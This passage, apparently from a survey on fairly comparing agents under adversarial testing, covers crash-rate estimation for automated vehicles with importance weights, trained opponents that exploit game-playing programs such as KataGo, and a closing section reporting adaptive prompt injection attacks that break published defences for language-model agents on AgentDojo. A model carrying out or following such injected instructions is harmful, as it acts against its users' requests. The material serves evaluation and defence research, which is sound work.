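The network's training goal comes from the variance of the weighted estimate. For runs drawn from q, this variance is lowest when the average of W²y is lowest, which is

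Σ p(x)² r(x) / q(x).

The training runs can come from another distribution, b. The same sum is then the average of y · (p/q) · (p/b) over those runs, so the network's reward is the negative of that product. This rewards the network for making the estimate more precise, whereas most of the adversaries in earlier sections were rewarded for causing harm.

Crashes are so rare that ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress. The researchers therefore trained only on critical moments, joining them together as if nothing had happened in between. Mcity, the university's test centre, describes this as dropping the long stretches in which everyone behaves as expected. In one experiment, this removed 99.3% of the time steps.

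The choice of b strongly affected the results. When the network gathered its own training runs (b = q), the raw crash rate rose during training, which looked like success, but the finished environment underestimated the true crash rate. A network trained this way can stop producing crashes that are hard to estimate. Those crashes then also disappear from its training data, so the variance appears to fall. The researchers avoided this by gathering all the runs with a fixed rule that attacked with a probability of 1% and otherwise followed natural driving.

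In two-lane highway tests, the raw crash rate in the trained environment was 0.32%, about 20,000 times the natural rate of 1.58 in 10 million. The trained environment needed an average of 91,000 runs to reach the 30% margin, compared with 190 million in natural traffic. A count of crashes can still overstate the evidence. The 190 million natural runs would contain about 30 crashes, while the 91,000 adversarial runs would contain about 290. The adversarial runs needed almost ten times as many crashes to reach the same precision because the crashes had unequal weights, and a few heavily weighted ones could dominate the estimate.

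Feng, Sun and colleagues tested a second driving model in the same environment without any adjustment and again got an accurate crash rate, about 1,000 times faster than in natural traffic. This is the most relevant result for comparing agents. However, a test with a less suitable surrogate failed.

### When the surrogate has different weaknesses

In *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024), Yang, Bai and colleagues tested a car driven by the Intelligent Driver Model in an overtaking scenario where another car may pull in front of it. They built the test traffic from a more conservative surrogate, and the estimate failed to converge to the car's crash rate in natural traffic. According to the researchers, a surrogate that avoids trouble more often than the tested car can lead the test to omit scenarios that are critical for that car, and the estimated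 crash rate may then be too low.

This can happen without breaking the formal condition. In the cut-in example, suppose the surrogate crashes only in cut-ins, ε is 0.5 and the attacker makes one decision per run. The attacker then chooses a cut-in about half the time, and the probability of hard braking falls to half its natural value, from 0.001 to 0.0005. B would crash on average once in 20,000 runs, compared with once in 10,000 in natural traffic, so the adversarial test is less informative about B than a test with no adversary. After 10,000 runs, there would be a 61% chance that B had not crashed, and its estimate would then be zero.

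The first crash would then move the estimate abruptly. Winkelmann and colleagues warn that when the test gives a dangerous event a probability close to zero, the estimate can settle at one value and later rise sharply. A tester who stops as soon as the estimate looks stable may stop too early. Raising the smallest sampling probabilities helps somewhat, but it also means more runs in which nothing happens.

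### Mixing surrogates

Yang, Bai and colleagues solved the problem by building the traffic from three surrogates with normal, aggressive and conservative driving styles. With equal shares of each surrogate, the estimates converged to the natural crash rate for all three cars they tested. Together, the surrogates must cover the situations in which the tested car can crash, but they don't each have to match that car.

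Mixing surrogates reduces precision because many of the runs target weaknesses that a particular car doesn't have. With one altered decision and three surrogates used equally often, the estimate is at least roughly as precise as one from a third as many runs using only the best surrogate. But the traffic mixes the surrogates at every critical moment, so this guarantee weakens quickly in longer scenarios. With six critical moments, only one run in 729 would follow the best surrogate throughout.

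The researchers therefore adapted the shares to each car. They used early tests to estimate how likely the car was to crash after particular manoeuvres, concentrating on those where the surrogates' predictions were least accurate. They then chose the shares that best matched these estimates. The table gives the average number of runs, in millions, needed for a 30% margin.

| Tested car | Natural traffic | Equal mixture | Adapted mixture | Saving from adapting (%) |
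|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent Driver Model | 123 | 4.46 | 2.78 | 37.67 |
| Same model, recalibrated | 70.1 | 1.94 | 1.52 | 21.64 |
| Reinforcement learning policy | 157 | 5.74 | 3.67 | 36.06 |

Finding the shares took between 35,000 and 49,000 tests per car, which is little compared with the savings. The first car was identical to one of the surrogates, and the method gave that surrogate 95% of the mixture. The third car had no exact match, and its mixture was 65% one surrogate, 33% another and 2% the last.

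Adapting the test separately to each car doesn't change what the weighted rates estimate, so they stay comparable as long as the condition on q holds for both cars. But cutting a surrogate from a third of the mixture to 2% leaves much less protection against weaknesses that only it shares with the tested car, and early tests may not have revealed those weaknesses. Setting a minimum share for each surrogate, the same for every car, would make the comparison safer.

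### Correcting the estimate after the test

Testers can also gain precision after the runs are over. Suppose that 1,000 runs of the test tuned to A include 920 cut-ins, when the expected number is 900. A's crash count is then probably a little high, and the tester can correct for it because the expected number is known from the test's design. The number of cut-ins serves here as a control variate, a quantity that has a known average and is correlated with the result.

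Yang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates*, obtained theirs from the surrogates. If qⱼ is the test built from surrogate j and q is the mixture, then qⱼ(x)/q(x) − 1 has an average of exactly zero over runs from the mixture. In any actual sample the average will differ slightly from zero by chance. The corrected estimate is

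μ̂ = (1/n) Σ [W(xᵢ) yᵢ − Σⱼ βⱼ (qⱼ(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ) − 1)],

where regression chooses the coefficients β that remove as much chance variation as possible. Because the subtracted terms average zero, the correction introduces no bias if β is fixed in advance. Estimating β from the same runs introduces a small one, which the researchers consider negligible in most cases.

This does not work directly for a long scenario because there are too many combinations of surrogates. Ten surrogates and ten seconds of traffic at ten decisions a second would give 10¹⁰⁰ combinations. The researchers therefore included only the critical moments and fitted a separate regression for each number of critical moments in a run.

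In the overtaking scenario, the correction reduced the number of runs needed by a factor of about 10 on average across twelve versions of the Intelligent Driver Model. The smallest reduction, 6.8-fold, was for the version identical to one of the surrogates, and the largest was 13.4-fold. Differences between car and surrogate degraded the uncorrected estimate more than the corrected one. The correction should therefore narrow the gap in precision between a car that resembles a surrogate and one that doesn't, but it can't account for a type of crash that never occurred in the test.

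A tester may also have no good surrogate at the start. In *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) train a neural network on one agent's failures and use it to predict where another agent will fail. When tests are plentiful, they retrain the network on the new agent's results as testing proceeds. When tests are scarce, they keep three networks and adjust only the share of each, using importance weights to correct for the test's bias towards dangerous situations. In both cases, a fixed share of the tests starts from randomly drawn natural situations, so that every possible failure remains reachable.

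They tried this on two games with several cooperating agents and on a simulated walking robot. The measure was average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model ranks actual failures above safe cases. After 10,000 tests, the results were:

| Task | Original network | Retrained network | Adjusted mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catching prey | 0.081 | 0.104 | 0.146 |
| Reaching landmarks | 0.119 | 0.213 | 0.541 |
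| Walking | 0.182 | 0.208 | 0.223 |

Adjusting the mixture worked better in all three tasks, but one of the mixture's three networks had learned from the tested agent itself. The experiment therefore shows that the method can pick out a well-matched surrogate when there is one. The researchers measured how well the networks predicted failures, not how accurately the tests estimated a failure rate, so how much the method would improve a comparison of crash rates is still unknown.

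### Dependence on the traffic model

The numerator of every weight is a natural probability taken from a traffic model. If real drivers brake hard twice as often as drivers in the model, B's true crash rate in the example is 2 in 10,000, while A's stays at 1 in 10,000. The test would still show a tie, and more runs would make the estimates more precise without correcting the error.

An error that raises both cars' crash rates by the same proportion doesn't change their ranking, but it does affect a comparison with people. Feng, Yan and colleagues compared their two cars with American drivers, who average 479,000 miles between highway accidents, and concluded that the rule-based car was about as safe as people and the learned car was safer. That conclusion holds only if the absolute frequency of dangerous behaviour is right.

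To check the traffic model, the researchers simulated about 20,000 kilometres and found speeds and gaps between vehicles very similar to those in the recordings. But crash rates depend on rare manoeuvres, and a close match in ordinary traffic is weak evidence that the model gets their frequency right. The recordings contained only about 14,000 lane changes to cover every combination of speeds and distances. If no recorded driver made a particular manoeuvre in a given situation, the model gives it zero natural probability there. The adversarial traffic never produces it either, because both terms in the formula for q contain the natural probability. The share of natural driving, ε, protects against a poor surrogate but not against gaps in the traffic data.

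The model also assumes that vehicles choose their manoeuvres independently at each step. Two cars that each brake hard with probability 0.001 would do so together once in a million steps. If both drivers can see the same obstacle, they will brake together far more often. The model leaves out weather and perception errors as well, because the recordings were made in dry daylight and the tests varied only the traffic.

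Feng, Sun and colleagues tested the method on two tracks, where a real car running the open-source driving system Autoware responded to virtual traffic. They reached the 30% margin after only 156 runs on the highway track and 117 on the urban one. However, the virtual traffic followed simplified formulas, because the full model would still have needed around 10,000 runs after the reduction, which was too much work for the team. The results show that the procedure works with a physical car, but the crash rates apply to the simplified traffic.

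Realism and precision are separate problems, and Winkelmann and colleagues used a different simulation for each. They chose dangerous tests by exploring a car's behaviour in a simple two-dimensional simulation, then ran those tests in a detailed three-dimensional one. Errors in the simple simulation make the estimate less precise but don't bias it, provided every relevant event remains possible. Errors in the detailed simulation, or in the assumed frequencies of events, still carry over to the result.

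Testers can check a comparison by recalculating the weights with different natural frequencies. If A and B swap places when the frequency of hard braking changes within a plausible range, the traffic data are too uncertain to rank them. In a simple case like the example, testers can apply the new weights to the recorded crashes without new runs.

### Deliberate attackers

Even a perfectly accurate natural crash rate is little guide to how an agent would fare against someone trying to make it crash. Suppose B also crashes whenever another car makes a particular sequence of movements, which has a one-in-a-billion probability in natural driving. This would raise B's natural crash rate by only 0.001%, but an attacker who knew the sequence could use it every time.

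Importance weights discount events that are rare in natural driving, which is correct for ordinary traffic but removes the information that matters when the concern is an attacker. An attack has no natural probability to use as the weight's numerator, because how often it occurs depends on how well it works against the car being tested. Fixing a weakness would change which attacks are attempted as well as how often they succeed.

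The raw crash rate in the Michigan environment cannot replace a worst-case test either, because its attackers use only manoeuvres that the traffic model allows, and the trained version is optimised for a precise estimate, not for the most harmful attack. In a separate experiment, Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a network to control the eight nearest vehicles and rewarded it for crashes. In one resulting scenario, three vehicles surrounded the tested car and left it nowhere to go. This search is closer to what a deliberate attacker would do, but the crash rate it produces is again specific to the car the network trained against.

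## Training a new opponent against each agent

To compare how two agents would fare against deliberate attackers, a tester can train a new opponent against each agent, using the same method and budget, and see how badly each agent does against its own opponent.

In rock-paper-scissors, if a new opponent is trained against each player, rock loses every round to paper and scissors loses every round to rock, so the two players tie. The shared opponent in Section 1 put scissors far ahead. Fitting the opponent to the agent no longer distorts the comparison, because a real attacker would do the same. But the comparison is fair only if both opponents are equally good at exploiting their targets, which was already doubtful on the diagonal of the *AdvSim* matrix.

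### Exploitability

Take a two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Let v(A, b) be agent A's average result against opponent b, and v* its average result when both sides play optimally. The opponent that does A the most harm is the best response to A, and A's exploitability is

E(A) = v* − min_b v(A, b).

An optimal player has an exploitability of zero. In rock-paper-scissors with one point a round, v* is 0, so a player who always plays rock has an exploitability of 1.

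Calculating an exact best response requires working through the whole game, which is feasible for small poker variants but not for Go, which has roughly 10¹⁷⁰ decision points. The exact calculation is the better choice where it is feasible. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) solves for exact best responses, on the grounds that tests against fixed opponents can reward brittle agents that only exploit those opponents' flaws.

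In larger games, testers train an opponent b̂ and hope that it comes close to the best response. Since no opponent can do more harm than the best response,

v* − v(A, b̂) ≤ E(A).

The trained opponent's win rate is a lower bound on the agent's exploitability. If the opponent wins 97% of its games, the best possible opponent wins between 97% and 100%, so the estimate is nearly exact. The tester learns very little from a 5% win rate, because the best possible opponent could win anywhere from 5% to 100% of its games.

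Lower bounds on how often each agent can be beaten don't limit the difference between the agents. Suppose the best possible opponents would beat A in 80% of games and B in 50%. If the trained opponents reach half of the best possible win rate against A and nine-tenths of it against B, they win 40% and 45% of games. A then looks slightly safer, although its worst case is much worse.

### How close a learned opponent comes

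Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, measured this shortfall in games where they could also calculate the exact answer. They froze the tested agent and trained a neural network combined with a tree search to beat it. The search can use the tested agent's policy to predict its replies. In card games, it also uses that policy to estimate which hidden cards the agent holds.

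They tried the method on Liar's Dice and on Leduc poker, a very small poker variant. One tested agent played at random, and the other, called A2C after its learning algorithm, had trained for 100,000 games. The figures are the opponent's average winnings, added over the two seats.

| Game | Tested agent | Learned opponent | Exact best response | Share recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice | Random | 1.47 | 1.56 | 94 |
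| Liar's Dice | A2C | 1.53 | 1.58 | 97 |
| Leduc poker | Random | 4.07 | 4.74 | 86 |
| Leduc poker | A2C | 4.46 | 4.78 | 93 |

The learned opponents came fairly close to the true values and ranked the agents correctly. But in Leduc poker the measured difference between the agents was 0.39 instead of 0.04, about ten times too large, because training recovered 93% of the true value against A2C and only 86% against the random player. That is accurate enough to show that both agents are weak, but not to measure a small difference between them.

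A strong general player can't replace an opponent trained against the agent, because optimal play protects a player from losing but isn't designed to exploit a particular opponent's mistakes. Timbers and colleagues also ran A2C against a nearly optimal player, which won only 30% of the maximum possible in Leduc poker and 87% in Liar's Dice.

In a much larger poker game, they tested three simple agents whose exploitability they could work out by hand. They compared the learned opponent with local best response, an older method that combines a shallow search with a poker-specific rule of thumb. Winnings are measured in big blinds per game, where a big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets.

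| Tested agent | Learned opponent | Local best response | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Always calls | 1.61 | 2.31 | 2.33 |
| Plays at random | 8.71 | 5.69 | 8.80 |

Each method works almost perfectly against two of the agents but wins only about two-thirds of the possible amount from the third. Local best response uses a rule of thumb that assumes its opponent always calls, so it does well against the agent that does. It does badly against the random player because winning the maximum from that player requires looking several moves ahead.

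Timbers and colleagues then attacked their own replica of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games. In chess, the learned opponent beat a version saved after 50,000 training batches but no version from 100,000 batches onwards. This doesn't show that the later versions were hard to exploit, because even with search, the agent could not beat Stockfish, a conventional chess program, above level 5. The researchers suspect that the opponent started from random play, never won, and so had no signal to learn from.

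In Go, the learned opponent beat AlphaZero no matter how much search AlphaZero used, although the exploit took much longer to find when AlphaZero searched more. The opponent won because the computer scoring rules left dead stones on the board at the end of the game. Human players would have removed them, and AlphaZero would have won.

### The opponent that beat KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an opponent that could run KataGo's neural network on any position but could not read its weights. It learned by playing frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early versions that didn't search and moving to stronger ones as its win rate rose.

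The first opponent the researchers trained won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, by getting it to pass too early. After they patched this fault, the opponent lost all 1,000 games. They then trained a new opponent against the patched program, and it found a different weakness. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo usually puts its chance of winning above 99% until shortly before the capture.

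This second opponent won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits (search steps) per move, a setting at which KataGo plays well beyond human strength. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million visits. Training it took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo. It otherwise plays Go poorly and loses to human amateurs, so amateurs beat the opponent, the opponent beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs.

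Without further training, the opponent won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Using it as a shared test would make KataGo look by far the weakest of the three, but all three share the weakness it exploits. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the game records and used it to beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits. Other people have since beaten ELF OpenGo and several more programs the same way. The trained opponent, however, carries out the attack in a way that suits KataGo, and its search models KataGo's replies. The search budgets also differed, since ELF OpenGo had 80,000 search steps per move according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

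It was unclear in Section 2 whether retraining on adversarial scenarios had made a driving system safer or only made the old scenarios ineffective. Answering that requires a new search against the retrained system, which researchers have done in Go. KataGo's developer began adding positions from the attack to its training in December 2022. By May 2023, the old opponent won none of 50 games, even with KataGo limited to 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the opponent further against the new versions, and it won 47% of 400 games with KataGo at 4,096 visits.

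*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of KataGo and a new Go program built on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network from KataGo's. The table gives the opponents' win rates in percent, with the tested program's visits per move in brackets.

| Tested program | Opponent trained against other versions or programs | Opponent trained against this program |
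|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 0 (32) | 47 (4,096) |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 3 (4,096) | 75 (4,096) |
| Vision-transformer program | 2.5 (512) | 78 (65,536) |

KataGo also went through nine rounds in which it learned to beat the latest opponent and the opponent then trained against the new version. The final version lost only a few percent of its games to the opponents it had trained against, but the next opponent, trained against that version, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits. The defences helped, since attacks took more compute and were less reliable at high visit counts, but they helped much less than the results against the old opponents suggested.

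The same pattern occurs outside games. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attacked a neural network that corrects errors in quantum computers. After adversarial training, successful attacks on the network's main weak point fell by 96%, from 36,610 to 1,339. A new attacker trained from scratch found a different weak point, which then accounted for most of the successful attacks.

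### Counting the attacker's effort

A strong chess player who loses to one very clever line of play has the same exploitability as a player who always resigns, because the best response beats both every time. Timbers and colleagues therefore suggest looking at how much training an opponent needs to find the exploit.

Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, used this measure to test a defence. They trained agents against populations of 20, 40, 60 or 80 separate opponents, rather than only against themselves as in self-play. The main game was Laser Tag, in which two players move around a grid and score by hitting each other with a beam. They trained each agent for 25 million steps, froze it, and then trained three new attackers against it for up to 50 million steps. They used five agents of each kind, trained from different random seeds.

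Attackers needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to outscore the self-play agents, and almost twice as many to outscore the agents trained with 80 opponents. The number of steps needed generally rose with the size of the opponent population, though the results were noisy and the gains shrank as the population grew. The defender also needed about 80 times as much computing to train with the largest population as with self-play.

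The ranking reverses if the attackers continue training, and self-play agents end up looking more robust. Attackers facing population-trained agents kept improving, while the average score against self-play agents fell after about 20 million steps. But an attacker could save its policy when it was doing best, so the fall is a sign of unstable training rather than a stronger target. *VGC-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for Pokémon battles, avoids this problem by using the highest win rate an attacker reaches during training. It also trains a separate attacker for each team that the tested agent can play.

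Tseng and colleagues define this kind of robustness as the least compute that any training method needs to produce an opponent that wins a stated share of games. Testers can try only a few methods, so the compute they measure is an upper bound on the true minimum. A poor search therefore makes the tested agent look more robust than it is, because it understates the harm an opponent could do and overstates the compute needed to train one.

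The comparison also depends on how effort is measured. The opponent that beat the vision-transformer program needed 2,632 GPU-days of training, including the training of the earlier opponent it started from. Another opponent, which won 91% of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo at 512 visits, needed 1,865. By this measure, the transformer program took 1.4 times as much effort to exploit. Tseng and colleagues also express effort as a share of the computing used to train the target, which gives 467% for the transformer program and 6% for KataGo, a ratio of about 80. Most of that difference arises because the researchers used far less computing to train the transformer program than went into KataGo.

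### A colliding car for each planner

Behzadan and Munir (2018), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning Framework for Benchmarking Collision Avoidance Mechanisms in Autonomous Vehicles*, applied the same method to driving. In the racing simulator TORCS, they trained one car to collide with each of two others. The first target used model-predictive control, which repeatedly plans ahead with a model of the car's motion, and the second used a policy learned by reinforcement learning. The attacker earned 200 points for a collision and lost points for its distance from the target. These are averages over 100 runs:

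| | Model-predictive car | Learned car |
|---|---|---|
| Training episodes until the attacker converged | 470 | 890 |
| Simulated seconds until collision | 22.44 | 51.31 |
| Attacker's final reward | 13,900 | 15,400 |

Behzadan and Munir conclude that the learned car withstands deliberate collisions better. The first two rows support this conclusion, but the attacker earned more against the learned car, which they themselves interpret as weaker robustness. They stress that valid comparisons require the same learning model and settings throughout, and they followed this rule. However, the attacker's network had the same architecture as the learned car's, so identical settings may not have been neutral between the two targets.

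Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden, in *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies*, object that an unconstrained attacker is likely to drive unlike any person. In Behzadan and Munir's examples, the attacker comes up from behind at high speed. The target can hardly avoid such a collision, and the attacker would be at fault.

One experiment compared a car trained to imitate human driving with one trained by reinforcement learning. The attacker, whose speed, braking and acceleration were limited, drove ahead of the tested car on a straight highway, so in any collision between them the tested car had run into the vehicle in front. The attacker's training ran five times for each car in each of four speed ranges, with 2,500 episodes per run. The imitation car crashed 11,227 times and the reinforcement learning car 16 times.

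Ordinary testing had suggested the opposite ranking. In ten hours of simulated driving behind a vehicle performing manually designed manoeuvres, neither car crashed, but the imitation car stayed at least 23.8 metres away, while the other came as close as 7.8 metres.

A difference of 11,227 to 16 is unlikely to come from the search alone, but the smaller number depends heavily on how long the search runs. In one speed range, the reinforcement learning car first crashed, on average, in episode 2,451 of 2,500, so a slightly shorter search would probably have found no crashes. In two other ranges it never crashed, but the published table lists 0.0 episodes until the first collision, which would literally mean that the car failed immediately. Testers should record such a run as "not exploited within 2,500 episodes", and they should not average effort over successful attacks alone.

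### Equal compute and unequal attacks

Testers often give every attacker the same amount of training. For example, when a game is too large for an exact calculation, *NashPG* (2025) trains a new attacker for 10,000 updates against each saved version of a game-playing agent. Equal training makes the comparison fair only if the attacker learns equally well against each target.

A new opponent may fail to find an agent's faults because its reward is sparse. An attacker rewarded only for winning learns nothing until its first win, which may come late because the target is strong or because the target's faults are hard to stumble on. Kuutti and colleagues avoided this by rewarding the attacker more as the gap to the tested car shrank. Wang and colleagues started their opponent against weak versions of KataGo and trained it to predict features of the game besides the winner, so it could learn even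 from lost games. These methods may explain why their attack made progress in Go while the learned opponent in chess stalled.

The target's interface can also affect whether an attack succeeds. In a second game, Czempin and Gleave's attackers failed against self-play agents until the researchers added a channel for messages that had no effect on the game. An optimal player would ignore the messages, but attackers used them to confuse the agents. The earlier failures don't show whether the agents without the channel were sound or had weaknesses that this attack could not find.

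Training can also settle on a mediocre attack, as it can with attacks on language-model agents. In the nine-round experiment, the fifth, sixth and eighth versions of KataGo did relatively well against the opponents trained to beat them. On those results alone, these three would have looked more robust than the others. But the ninth opponent beat every version, and Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier opponents had become stuck.

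The compute spent training an opponent can also be a misleading measure of how hard an agent is to exploit. Tseng's team spent 1,098 GPU-days adapting an opponent to the December 2023 version of KataGo, but only 293 adapting another to the May 2024 version, which had received more adversarial training. This doesn't mean the older version was almost four times as hard to exploit, because the second opponent beat it more often than the first did, winning 35% of games compared with 27% at 65,536 visits. The researchers think the longer run was slow because of its training schedule and because it happened upon a narrow form of the attack that was hard to improve.

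### Making the comparison fairer

Using several kinds of optimiser reduces the risk of relying on one that suits a target badly. In the large poker game, each method alone recovered only about two-thirds of the exact value for one of the agents, but the better of the two recovered at least 98.9% for every agent. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) trains attackers with three algorithms and reports the highest score. Two of the algorithms reached at least 94% of the third's score in every setting. This is reassuring, but it would not reveal a weakness that all three had missed, so the methods should differ substantially. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which needs no training and searches for a varied collection of situations in which an agent fails.

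Repeating the training from different random seeds shows how much the result depends on luck. Kuutti and colleagues found that each run tended to settle on a single way of causing crashes, which differed between runs. KataGo's developer, in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, likewise considers the form of ring attack an opponent learns rather arbitrary, since the opponent has little reason to look further once one form works. But more seeds do not help with a fault that every run shares. Timbers and colleagues repeated their chess attack and got similar results each time.

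Training a larger attacker is another useful but limited check. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) trained attackers against Solly, an agent that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker. The attackers won about 1.0 unit a round against an early version of Solly and about 0.25 against later ones. Attackers with hidden layers four times as large did no better, so network size probably wasn't what limited them. But all the attackers used the same learning algorithm, which may have worked less well against a more sophisticated target.

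Testers can calibrate an optimiser on small games before relying on it in large ones. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) reports a poker agent's winnings as a share of the exact maximum against each opponent. If an attacker's share of the maximum varied widely between types of target, a tester would know not to draw strong conclusions from small differences between those types.

Reporting the whole curve of harm against effort is better than choosing one budget, because two curves can cross. An opponent trained against the defended, nine-round version of KataGo won over 60% of games at 256 visits after 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original opponent had learned to exploit the undefended program. But at 4,096 visits its win rate levelled off at 4%, whereas the original attack had carried over quickly to high search budgets. The defended version was easier to exploit at low search budgets and harder at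 high ones.

That 4% was also far from the worst case, since the ninth opponent, descended from the eight before it, won 59% of games against the same program at the same 4,096 visits. Starting a new attacker from opponents found for other agents, known as a warm start, can therefore uncover much more than a single fresh run. It can also keep the search close to attacks already found, so Tseng and colleagues began some runs from an early opponent that had not yet learned the ring attack. In one of these runs, they found a new weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones.

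Warm starts are fair only if every agent gets them. If the attacker for B starts from the opponent found for A, while A's attacker started from nothing, B faces the result of two searches and A of one. Testers can put all the opponents in a common pool, adapt each of them to every agent with the same budget, and then run every agent against the whole pool. Each agent's score is the most harm that any opponent does to it:

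Ê(A) = max_b [v* − v(A, b)].

Adding an opponent to the pool can only raise this lower bound or leave it unchanged. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026) uses a similar pool in training. In each of six rounds, it trains a new attacker, then scores the earlier versions of its agent against all the attackers found so far.

Taking the highest win rate biases the result upward when each opponent's rate comes from only a few games. If 20 opponents each had a true win rate of 50% and played 50 games, the best of them would win about 63% on average, by luck alone. An agent that faced more opponents, or more saved versions of the same one, would look worse just for that reason. Choosing the opponent on one set of games and measuring its win rate on another avoids this bias. Wang and colleagues played 50 games with each saved version of their opponent to follow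 its progress, and about 1,000 with the strongest.

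## Adaptive prompt injection against software agents

In a prompt injection attack, the attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working, such as emails, web pages or the output of other programs. The attack succeeds if the agent follows these instructions, which its user never asked for.

The system under test is usually a language model combined with a defence, such as a filter that removes suspicious text. A fixed test uses the same stored attacks against every system. In an adaptive test, the attacker adjusts its attacks to each system separately, using the results of earlier attempts, as the opponents in Section 8 do in training. As with those opponents, the comparison is fair only if every system faces an equally capable attacker.

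### Strong on fixed tests, weak on adaptive ones

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) reported attacks on twelve published defences, some against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which the user is the one trying to misuse the model. Most of the original papers had reported attack success near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. Two of the defences were Spotlighting, which marks off outside text from the user's instructions, and prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after that text. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two, while an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both.

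These results show that the defences can be broken, but not which is stronger. The researchers chose whichever attack they expected to work best against each defence, assumed ample computing power and tested each defence the way its original paper had. They warn that the numbers may not be comparable across defences. Their contest for human attackers produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on prompt sandwiching, but ranking the two defences would also require the number of attempts on each.

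Two studies from June 2026 ran the same attackers against every defence. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, tested ten defences on five models. For each combination, the attacker had six rounds to improve each attack and learned only how often it succeeded. These are some of the attack success rates on AgentDojo, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent:

| Defence | Fixed attack (%) | Adaptive attack (%) |
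|---|---|---|
| None | 59 (calculated) | 52.4 |
| DataFilter | 12.6 | 33.4 |
| ProtectAI | 7.2 | 15.4 |
| DRIFT | 2.6 | 6.4 |
| PIGuard | 0.0 | 28.0 |

PIGuard, a classifier that removes suspicious sentences, is the best of these four defences against the fixed attack but third against the adaptive one. It trails ProtectAI, another classifier, by 12.6 points over 389 cases, a gap too large to be due to chance.

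With no defence, the adaptive attack succeeded slightly less often than the fixed one, partly because the researchers required each new attack to differ from those it started from. Its higher success rate against PIGuard therefore seems to come mostly from fit to that defence, which is the interaction term in Section 1. Ma and colleagues have released the attacks they optimised for each model and defence, so testers could run each set against the other defences and fill in a transfer matrix.

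DRIFT ranked first, but it probably looks safer than it is because the attacks were not optimised against exactly the system they were scored on. DRIFT holds the agent to a plan based on the user's request, and a second language model checks each step. To save money, the researchers used one model as the checker when optimising the attacks and another when scoring them. The same applies to Progent, which restricts the tools an agent may use. The attacks on PIGuard, by contrast, faced the same defence during optimisation and scoring.

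The average also depends on the mix of tasks. Against PIGuard, the adaptive attack succeeded in 54% of cases where the user left the choice of action to outside content, but in 17% where the user specified everything. Only 24 of the 389 cases were of the first kind, and a benchmark with more of them would make PIGuard look worse. Against Progent and DRIFT, the attack succeeded in at most 11% of cases for every kind of task.

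A defence can also stop attacks by keeping the agent from completing ordinary tasks. With DeepSeek-v4-Pro as the agent, PIGuard reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 89.5% to 54.4%. CaMeL, which tracks where each piece of data came from, was the most effective defence overall but reduced this share the most on four of the five models. Evaluations therefore need to report the share of ordinary tasks completed alongside the attack success rate.

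### When the adaptive test uses different cases

In the other June study, He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, ran six adaptive attackers against eight defences, including their own, RETA. Three of the defences had looked strong on fixed tests. The table gives the highest success rate that any attack reached against them, with the small model Qwen3-4B as the agent:

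| Defence | Highest rate, fixed attacks (%) | Highest rate, adaptive attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2 | 57.5 |
| MetaSecAlign | 4.5 | 25.0 |
| MELON | 6.0 | 30.0 |
| PIGuard | 5.7 | 50.0 |

The two columns are based on different cases. The fixed attacks covered 420 cases, but adaptive attacks are resource-intensive, so the researchers ran them on only 40, which they chose because the undefended model had already failed them. This choice could account for part of each rise. The undefended model's highest rate rose by 11 points, which gives a rough idea of how much harder the second test was when there was no defence to adapt to. The other three rose by between 20 and 44 points, so case selection is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

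Choosing cases that the undefended model failed also amounts to a panel filter with one member (Section 3), which should make the undefended model look worse compared with its defended versions. PIGuard still gave no measurable protection in the adaptive test. Averaged over the six attackers, attacks succeeded in 33.8% of cases with it and 32.1% without it.

Changing the attacker could reverse the ranking of two defences. With an attacker called TAP, DataSentinel failed 3 of the 40 cases and MELON failed 11. With another, Genetic Search, DataSentinel failed 20 and MELON failed 12. This is one of the largest reversals among many possible pairs, so luck may have exaggerated it, but the difference in failure rates changed by 40 percentage points, from 20 in DataSentinel's favour to 20 in MELON's. Genetic Search could also make 200 queries per case, while two of the other attackers could make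 only 80.

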